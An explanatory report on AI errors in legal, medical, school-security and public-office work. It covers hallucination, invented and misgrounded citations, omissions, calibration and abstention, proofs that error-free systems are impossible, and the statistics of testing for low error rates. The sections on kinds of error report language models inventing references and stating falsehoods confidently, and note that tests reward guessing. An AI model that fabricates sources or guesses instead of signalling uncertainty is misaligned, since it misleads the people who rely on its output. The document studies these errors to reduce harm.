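# AI errors in high-stakes use: uncertainty signals, verification and accuracy requirements

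## Errors, harm and the terms used to describe them

Lawyers, doctors, schools and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to look up case law, summarise patient records, monitor security cameras and draft decisions. Two types of system are common in this work. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as "gun" and "no gun". A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Both make errors, which are outputs that are false, unsupported by their stated source, or wrong for the task. A use is high-stakes if an uncaught error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, rights or money.

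People who buy, regulate or answer for AI systems in high-stakes use can demand that errors never occur, or they can accept that some will and set up the work so that someone catches them in time. Which position makes sense depends on what goes wrong and how errors lead to harm.

### Kinds of error

The plainest kind of error is a false statement of fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, with a university and a year, and none had the title or the year right. They also asked another model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

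An invented source is a reference to something that does not exist. According to *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citation validity, a language model produces one by combining author names, venues and technical terms that often occur together in a research field. Because citations follow a rigid template, the invented reference looks just like a real one. Judges have also found invented sources in court filings. But people garbled references long before chatbots existed, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of four large collections of scientific papers, treats only the rise in untraceable citations above the earlier level as a sign of machine invention.

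A real reference can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) give the hypothetical example of an answer that correctly affirms a constitutional right to same-sex marriage in the United States but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police questioning. They call such an answer "misgrounded". They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because a search will find the cited case. Only a reader who reads and understands the decision will see the problem.

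An omission leaves out something that the task required. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4, a model from 2023, summarise 100 emergency department notes. Physicians found that 47 of the summaries lacked relevant clinical information; one did not mention a concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose. Omissions are hard to catch because there is no false sentence to check. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) tested six models, and every one scored higher for harm by omission than for harm by wrong advice, though Opus, one of the six, also did the scoring.

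Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm without a cause. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that in October 2025 a gun-detection system from the company Omnilert mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun when a student was holding it at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A false negative is a missing alarm. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a schoolmate at Antioch High School in Nashville while another Omnilert system was running. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the gun was not in view of the cameras. The software therefore arguably had nothing to misclassify, although the result for the people in the cafeteria was the same as if it had missed a visible gun.

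A single percentage rarely covers both false alarms and missed detections. Maryland's inspector general for education found that 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County's schools were false positives, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. That figure is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of all camera images that the system misread. Because guns in schools are rare, even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms, so the share of images misread may be tiny. The figure also doesn't measure how many guns the system would miss.

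"Hallucination" causes more confusion than any of these other terms. Magesh and colleagues found that one executive at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters seemed to use it only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. The rival publisher LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, which was true at most in the sense that the links led to real documents. Williams and colleagues counted as a hallucination anything in a summary that was absent from the doctor's note. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucination into seven categories, including faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. Hallucination rates from these sources therefore cannot be compared with one another.

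The term "hallucination" is more useful in a narrower sense, for one kind of error: a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a similar definition and concludes that a wrong answer with an honest warning is still an error but not a hallucination. The warning gives the reader a reason to check the answer.

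### From error to harm

*Not again!* (2001), by Donald Berwick, a physician who led a US institute for improving health care, compares two errors. Berwick once rented a video from one shop and returned it to another. In the other case, a leukaemia patient died after doctors injected vincristine, a cancer drug meant for a vein, into the patient's spine. Both errors involved confusing two similar tasks, and Berwick called them "the same mistake", differing only in their consequences.

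Medicine has a formal scale for the difference between error and harm. The index of NCC MERP (2022), a US council for the prevention of medication errors, has nine categories. They range from circumstances that could cause an error, through errors that never reach the patient and errors that reach the patient without harm, to errors that may have contributed to a death. The second category includes a note that an error of omission always reaches the patient, which matters for AI too.

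Errors were common in the emergency summaries, but few were rated as potentially serious. Only 33 of the 100 GPT-4 summaries were free of errors. A physician scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7; the average was 0.57, and just three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst of these, GPT-4 filled a redacted gap in the note with a likely stroke, when the patient had a migraine. The scores are one physician's judgment of potential harm, not a record of what happened to patients, but they suggest that a raw error count is a poor measure of danger.

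The steps between error and harm can be written as a product:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of error × chance that it goes unnoticed × chance that someone acts on it × cost

Each probability applies only to the errors that remain after the previous step. Suppose an office uses an AI system to draft 10,000 benefit decisions a year, and 3% of the drafts, or 300, contain an error. If staff overlook 40% of these errors, 120 remain. If the office acts on half of those, 60 people receive a wrong decision. At an average cost of $2,000 each, the expected harm is $120,000 a year. The 60 wrong decisions are the residual error, meaning the error that is left after every check and reaches the person who acts.

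Halving any one factor halves the total if the others stay the same, but they may not. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. If the office's error rate fell from 3% to 1%, but staff became less watchful and overlooked 80% of errors instead of 40%, the number of wrong decisions would fall from 60 to 40, not to 20. Researchers call accepting wrong AI output "overreliance". A related term, "automation bias", is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence.

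The last factor, average cost, also needs care. An average of $2,000 across 60 errors could mean 60 modest losses, or 59 trivial ones and one family that loses its home. For high-stakes use, it is better to calculate the product separately for each kind of error than to pool them.

Safeguards act on different factors:

- A confidence signal is any number, word or mark by which a system shows how likely its answer is to be right. It can lower the chance that an error goes unnoticed, and the chance that someone acts on it, by showing people where to look. If the system uses the signal to withhold doubtful answers, it also lowers the chance of error.
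- Citation checking lowers the chance that an invented or unsupportive source goes unnoticed. It does little about omissions.
- Human review works on the same factor, and also on the chance that someone acts on the error, but only if the reviewer has the power to stop the process.
- A verifiable workflow delivers each result in a form that people or software can check before use, for instance against a test or a proof. It too makes errors harder to miss, and it can block a result that fails.

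None of these changes the number of uses or the harm an error causes. To change those, an organisation has to restrict where it uses the system or make its decisions easy to reverse.

The Kenwood case shows why the formula needs to treat noticing and acting separately. The students allege in their complaint, which no court has yet ruled on, that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that Omnilert's own monitoring team approved it (IBTimes UK, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*). Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed". According to the timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 three safety officials had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first patrol arrived at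 7:23, and police handcuffed four teenagers at gunpoint. School officials have maintained that the principal did not know of the cancellation. People had caught the error within two minutes, but the harm still followed because the correction did not stop the person who acted.

### Calibration, discrimination, abstention and coverage

The usefulness of a number like the 90% on the Kenwood alert depends on two properties that people often confuse.

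Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a confidence signal separates correct answers from wrong ones. The table shows ten answers, six right and four wrong, with the confidence that three imaginary systems might attach to each.

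| Answer | Result | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 7 | right | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 90% |

System A is perfectly calibrated, since six in ten of its 60% answers are right, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. System B is also calibrated (four of five right at 80%, two of five at 40%), and its scores help somewhat with that decision. System C is badly calibrated because it attaches 90% to answers that are all wrong. But it discriminates perfectly between right and wrong answers, so a user who knew this pattern could discard every answer below 95% and have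 no errors left. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) also shows, using only two answers, that neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other.

Expected calibration error measures calibration as the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. It is zero for A and B. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any system can reach zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A scores 0.5, which is chance level, while B scores about 0.71 and C scores 1.

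Real confidence signals can also have similar calibration errors but differ in resolution, which measures how much the share of right answers varies between confidence levels. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of obtaining a confidence from a language model and found calibration errors of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Yet agreement between repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of the confidence that the model put into words. The pooled calibration figures come from different sets of questions for each signal, so the comparison of calibration errors is only approximate.

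Discrimination matters most when a system may abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions that it answers. If systems A and B abstain whenever their confidence is below 50%, A still answers every question and makes four errors. B answers five questions and makes one error. Its coverage drops to 50%, and it withholds two right answers along with three wrong ones.

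OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model looks slightly better on accuracy alone, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

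How many correct answers a system must discard to reduce its error rate depends on its discrimination. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on realistic factual questions, it still had to discard about 28%. The loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

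Withholding medical advice can also cause harm. Wu and colleagues compared the AI systems they tested with an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. The adviser carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. A medical system that always abstained would never state a falsehood, but by this measure it would be more dangerous than any of the systems tested.

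### Preventing errors or catching them

Long before language models existed, hospitals faced the choice between forbidding errors and catching them. The statistician Thomas Nolan argued in *System changes to improve patient safety* (2000) that errors cannot be eliminated, but that the number of errors that harm patients should be reduced to zero. He wanted the designers of care to prevent errors, make the remaining ones visible so that staff can intercept them, and limit the harm from those that staff miss. For example, a pharmacist who reads a doctor's prescription can catch an error in it, and an antidote kept at the bedside can limit the harm if the error reaches the patient.

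Berwick agreed that care would never be free of errors but thought it could be free of injury. He saw little use in telling people to be careful. England's health service had already set a target of zero for the vincristine error, but it happened again. In his examples, better design did work. Anaesthetists used to connect nitrous oxide to the oxygen line by mistake, and this almost stopped once manufacturers made the two fittings incompatible.

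The fittings are also the best argument for demanding zero errors. They make an error impossible instead of catching it, and where that can be done, the demand is reasonable. But a fitting has to rule out only one wrong connection, whereas a language model that answers open questions can go wrong in more ways than anyone could list in advance. Demanding zero errors from such a model makes sense only if someone can build one that never errs and is still useful. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. If no more helpful model can match that, the safety of the person affected depends on how many errors the checks stop.

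## Whether an AI system can be built that is never wrong

Several researchers have proved that AI systems must make errors under certain assumptions. Some of the theorems assume that the system must answer every question, some allow it to abstain, and one group applies only to language models partway through training. Most of the researchers call any wrong answer a hallucination, so their results concern errors in general, not only confident falsehoods.

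### When the system must answer every question

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function, a procedure that takes any string of text and returns another string in finite time. They assume a "ground truth" function that assigns one correct answer to every string, and they count a model as wrong if its answer differs from the ground truth on even one string. They allow the model to train on any finite number of examples, all of them correct.

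Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. First, list the models, counting a model after each further training example as a separate entry. Then list all possible questions, and record every model's answer to every question in a table. With four models and yes-or-no answers, the corner of the table might look like this:

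| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes | no |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no | yes |

The last row reverses each answer on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 is wrong about question 2, and so on down the list, however long it is.

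Xu and colleagues then extend the result from one error per model to infinitely many. They choose the correct answer to the nth question so that it differs from the answers of the first n models in the list, which requires questions with more than two possible answers. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, and model 3 is wrong about every question from the third onwards. The proof works for any list that a program can generate, and such a list can include every model that runs in a practical amount of time. It also works for a single model, treated as a list of one.

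The proof's weakness is that it fixes the models first and then constructs a ground truth to contradict them. It shows that for any given list of models, some possible ground truth contradicts them all, but not that the facts of medicine or law do. And because a program can compute this ground truth, some program missing from the list gets every answer right.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version, in which every computable model errs infinitely often on the same ground truth. No program can compute acceptable answers for that ground truth, because such a program would itself be a model that never errs.

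Undecidable questions, which no program can answer correctly in every case, give a similar result without relying on correct answers constructed for the proof. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly for all programs. Imamura (2026) points out in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* that a system forced to answer yes or no must therefore sometimes be wrong. If it were always right, it would be the program that Turing ruled out. It must also be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many errors, a programmer could store the right answers to those questions in a table, and the system and the table together would solve the halting problem.

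Neither argument gives an error rate, and both depend on forcing the system to answer.

### When the system may abstain

A system can avoid all errors by answering nothing, so the useful question is how much a system can answer without making an error. Imamura addresses this question with a result from the 1950s and earlier work on computability, and claims no new mathematics.

A set is computable if a program can always decide, in finite time, whether something belongs to it. Two sets A and B with no members in common are computably inseparable if no computable set contains all of A and none of B. Logicians have proved that such pairs exist.

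Suppose that a system always finishes, never errs, and gives a definite answer to every question about a member of A or B. The right answer is "yes" for members of A and "no" for members of B, so the set S of inputs to which the system answers "yes" contains all of A and none of B. S is computable, because running the system on an input shows whether that input belongs to S. But no computable set can separate A from B, so the system must err, abstain on some member of A or B, or fail to finish.

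Mathematical statements provide an example. A consistent set of axioms for arithmetic to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies neither proves nor refutes some statements. The set of statements that the axioms prove and the set that they refute are computably inseparable. A system that never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms do prove or refute.

A system with unlimited time can do better by searching through all possible proofs, answering "yes" when it finds a proof and "no" when it finds a disproof. If a statement has neither, the system runs forever, and a waiting user can't tell whether it will ever answer. Imamura shows that for harder pairs of sets, even a system that may run forever can't answer correctly for every member of both sets.

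The obstacle disappears in a decidable theory, where an algorithm can settle every statement. Imamura's two examples are Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers with addition but not multiplication, and the theory of real closed fields, which covers the elementary algebra of real numbers. A program can be right about every statement in either theory, but this "says nothing about whether a deployed LLM will do so".

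Panigrahy and Sharan prove a related result by a different method in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They show that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. They call a system accurate if it always either answers correctly or abstains, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. A human-level system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

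The proof starts from any accurate system that checks whether programs always stop. The researchers construct a program called Gödel_program, which takes two inputs: another program, P, and a record of the checker's work. If the record is genuine and ends with the checker certifying that P always stops, Gödel_program runs P on the same two inputs and outputs something different from what P does. Otherwise it stops immediately.

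Anyone who trusts the checker can prove that Gödel_program always stops, because Gödel_program runs P only after the checker has certified P. But the checker can never certify Gödel_program. If it did, someone could feed Gödel_program its own code and the record of that certification, and the program would have to output something different from its own output. Calling the program faulty would also be an error, so the checker has to abstain, even though a person can solve the problem in a few lines.

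The person has an advantage only because they assume that the checker is accurate, and someone who doubted it couldn't complete the proof. The problem is also artificial, because it contains a description of the system that has to solve it. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding paths through networks, and to systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers. They accept that accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning may be compatible under looser definitions, which might be good enough in practice.

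### Facts that appear only once in the training data

Statistics can provide an error rate for a language model, but only for pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train this pretrained or "base" model further to make it a helpful assistant.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published the first bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai and colleagues extended it in a 2025 preprint to cover questions, abstentions and other types of error. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

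Their main idea is that generating a valid text is harder than recognising one. They turn any language model into a classifier that answers the question "Is this text valid?", and show that a model that does badly at this task must also generate errors:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **err** is the chance that a text generated by the model is an error.
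- **V** and **E** are the sets of valid and erroneous texts among all plausible ones, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them.
- **err_iiv** is the model's error rate on the "is it valid" test. Half of the test items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the source of the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The model counts as labelling a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|.
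- **δ** measures a mismatch between the model and the source of its training data. Take all the texts that the model labels valid, add up the probability that the model gives them, and do the same with their probability in the source. δ is the difference between the two totals.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two error rates. When the model labels an erroneous text valid, that text adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because errors make up half of the test and are all equally likely. The same text adds more than 1/|E| to err, because its probability is above the threshold. When the model labels a valid text invalid, it gives that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. If δ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold nearly the same total probability as the source does. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest must be on errors.

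For questions, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, there are 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years, and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The ratio is therefore 2/364, or about 0.005. If the source of the training data always gives a date for this person, and the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, each date gets 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is on the right date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 0.005 − 0, or about 0.995. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

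A model that always answers "I don't know" to this question never errs. Its err_iiv is also 0.5, but its δ is 1, because it gives all its probability to an answer that the source never gives for this person. The bound drops below zero, so it no longer rules anything out. In this framework, the only way a model can avoid errors on facts it can't learn is to depart from the text it learned from.

To turn the bound into a rate for a whole class of facts, we must estimate how many facts the training data miss. If one training example is removed at random, the chance that the remaining data lack its fact equals the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once. Turing showed that this share is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact from the same source will be new.

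For new facts with no pattern behind them, the model can do no better than chance on the "is it valid" test. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains this by imagining that the right answer is drawn at random only after training has finished. The average err_iiv on such facts is then 0.5, and doubling it gives 1, so each new fact counts in full towards err. A pretrained model's error rate is therefore at least the share of facts seen once, minus some small terms and δ. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

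The small terms matter when there is less data. The exact theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. With 20% of birthdays seen once and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples, but less than 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses the rest. Its error rate stays close to the share of facts seen once. In this idealised setting, repeated facts need not cause any errors.

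In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship between errors, facts seen once and calibration in real models. The exact numbers varied greatly with the type and size of model and with the data, so they treat the relationship as qualitative. The 20% in the birthday example is therefore not a forecast for any particular model. According to *Innovation* (2026), Kalai and Vempala's original framework defines a fact as whatever the source of the training data contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would err whenever it produced a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The later versions allow any definition of error.

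Rarity doesn't explain every error. The names of capital cities appear so often in training data that the bound sets no minimum for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Publications also tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other reference lists, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how neural networks store such information, since a plain database of titles would be more reliable. Models can also miscount letters. DeepSeek-V3, which reads text in chunks instead of single letters, answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, correctly found one.

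These bounds all concern pretrained models, because pretraining keeps δ small. If simply rescaling the model's probabilities could reduce δ, it would also improve the model's predictions, so pretraining tends to remove the mismatch. Further training serves other goals and can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues even argue in the preprint that a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated in the sense of δ. This differs from the calibration of stated confidence, because δ compares the probabilities of whole texts with those in the training source. They write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". As an example of a system that never hallucinates, they describe a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else. A vendor therefore can't use the bounds to excuse errors in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues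 say those errors persist partly because tests reward guessing.

### Confidence that the model's parts do not support

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) examines how a model combines what it has learned into an answer. It treats the model's internal components as bidders in an "auction of ideas", each with partial knowledge. An ideal answer would report the components' knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supply, draw on every relevant component, and be the best answer their knowledge allows.

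Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the components can guarantee all four when a question makes the components compete over a fact they all hold. A second theorem applies when the components give probabilities and assign different ones to the word that actually comes next. A third covers a simplified transformer, the design behind most language models. In the last two, the combined answer carries measurably more confidence than the components supplied. The size of this excess depends on how one divides the model into components and what one counts as each component's contribution.

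Karpowicz states that this excess confidence does not prove an answer false. A lucky guess can show it and still be right. The theorems also don't show that every model must fail, or that any model must fail on every question, because the conflict can disappear when the components don't compete or disagree.

In an example from the paper, a user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has learned that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but not how they ended. It could invent a tariff cut of 15%, or decline to answer and withhold what it has learned. It could also answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz objects that users may find this last reply unsatisfying. In a court or a clinic, that is a minor drawback, since the reply contains no error.

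Karpowicz also distinguishes between whether an answer is true and whether the evidence supports it. In the worst case, nothing inside a model can certify that an answer is true. But if someone outside the model decides what counts as evidence, it is sometimes possible to compute whether an answer goes beyond what that evidence implies. An answer that passes this check can still be false if the evidence is wrong.

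### Replies to the impossibility results

In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. They also write that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable. Both can be true because abstaining counts against accuracy but is not a hallucination.

This reply works against theorems that require an answer, but not against Imamura's, which already allows abstention and puts a limit on coverage. It also depends on the system abstaining at the right times, which is easiest when it has no knowledge of the subject. In Kalai and colleagues' example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Such estimates are imperfect, and the simulation by Yona and colleagues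 showed that a system that relies on them to abstain can lose many of its correct answers.

Suzuki and colleagues reply differently to theorems about infinitely many errors. An infinite set of inputs can still be very unlikely to come up. Suppose a system errs on every question longer than 10,000 characters and on no others. It is wrong about infinitely many questions, but if only one in a million of the questions users send is that long, its error rate is one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of error can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and advance knowledge of how long users' inputs tend to be. They conclude that a language model's failures in practice are caused by its data or its algorithms, not by diagonalisation.

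That conclusion is convincing for the errors people meet in practice. The halting problem is not why court filings contain made-up cases, for example. But "enough" data may be more than anyone can collect. The theorem makes no assumption about how the answers to different questions are related, so a question missing from the data could have any answer. The data would therefore have to cover almost everything users are likely to ask. Real data can fall far short of this. By the rule about facts seen once, if a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the data, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will be new.

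A negligible probability of error is also not zero. Suzuki and colleagues compare their result with Claude Shannon's coding theorem for noisy channels, a field where engineers often ignore sufficiently improbable errors. They add that how much such errors matter in practice can depend on the field. If a system's error rate is one in a million, a health service that uses it ten million times a year should expect ten errors a year. That rate is also an average over all users. It could be much higher for a patient with a rare disease, who may ask mostly unusual questions.

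### Which demands for zero errors can be met

| Demand | Can a system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Answer every yes-or-no question correctly, including whether any given program stops | No. The halting problem rules it out. |
| Never err, always finish, and settle every arithmetic statement that the axioms prove or refute | No. The two kinds of statement are computably inseparable. |
| Answer every question that users ask, and never err | No. Some real questions are unanswerable. |
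| Never state a falsehood | Yes, by abstaining on everything. |
| Never err on a fixed list of questions with known answers, and abstain on the rest | Yes, by looking the answers up. |
| Never err on statements in a decidable theory | Yes in principle, by running the algorithm that settles them. |

No computability theorem rules out a system that is right about every answerable question. People can ask only finitely many questions of a given length, and for any finite set of questions a table of right answers exists, even if nobody knows what it contains. But nobody has such a table for most questions in courts, clinics and public offices. Experts often establish only later, or continue to dispute, whether a symptom points to a stroke or whether a precedent applies to a new case.

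Zero errors is therefore a reasonable demand where someone can write down a rule for the right answer and a program can apply it in the time available. For example, a program can check whether a quoted sentence appears word for word in a judgment, calculate the sum owed under a fixed benefit formula, or verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language. However, Kalai and colleagues note that some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, have a definite answer that no practical computer can find, so the system has to abstain or guess.

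Even a perfect program is only right about the question it receives. If a clerk enters the wrong income, a flawless benefit calculator will produce the wrong payment, and a quotation can match the judgment word for word without supporting the lawyer's argument. An organisation can require the calculation or the match to be free of errors, but there is usually no exact rule for deciding whether the income is right or the quotation is relevant. Where there is no such rule, a buyer can ask for a low error rate at a stated coverage, and then has to check whether the system achieves it.

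## What testing can show about a low error rate

A buyer can check an error rate by running the system on cases with known answers and counting the errors. One error refutes the claim that a system never errs, but a test without errors cannot confirm it unless the test covers every input the system could ever receive. A system that errs very rarely could also pass the test, so a flawless result can only put an upper limit on the error rate.

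### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same chance p of erring on every case, and that an error on one case makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. It then gets one case right with a probability of 1 − p, and n cases in a row with a probability of (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any error rate that would give such a flawless run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't reject is the solution of

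(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, the limit is 1%, so an office that makes 10,000 benefit decisions a year could still face up to 100 errors. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires about 3 million cases without an error. If an expert took five minutes to check each answer, that would take 250,000 hours, or 125 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

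Even good systems can fail such a test. A system that errs once in a million cases on average has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million without an error. One that errs a tenth as often will still fail about a quarter of the time. If one error occurs in n cases, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the buyer needs about 4.7 million cases to support the same claim.

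### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago. An often-quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

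In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a failure chance of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

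Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because frequent faults show up first and leave the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also calculate that, for someone with no other evidence, 1,000 hours without a failure gives only even odds that the program will run for another 1,000 without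 one.

Butler and Finelli's figures are for software that handles ten inputs a second. They acknowledge that testing is easier when inputs arrive less often. If a system receives one input a month in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only 16 days. An AI system that drafts legal or medical documents is closer to this case, because it can answer test questions much faster than an office would send real ones. But Butler and Finelli note that a tester must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

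Cheaper computing has made judging the outputs the main difficulty in testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article, write that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing, so more of the doubt falls on the "test oracle", the means of telling right outputs from wrong ones. They also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, on how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

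A mathematical proof that a program has no faults supports the claim that it never fails, whereas a test supports only a limit on how often it fails. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. Suppose a medical system errs on 0.1% of routine questions and 10% of questions about rare diseases. In a test where 1% of the questions concern rare diseases, its error rate will be about 0.2%. In a specialist clinic where 20% of the questions do, the same system's error rate will be about 2.1%. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same effect in operating systems, whose reliability differed greatly from one site to another. A buyer should therefore draw test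 cases at random from the work the system will do, and test rare but dangerous kinds of case separately.

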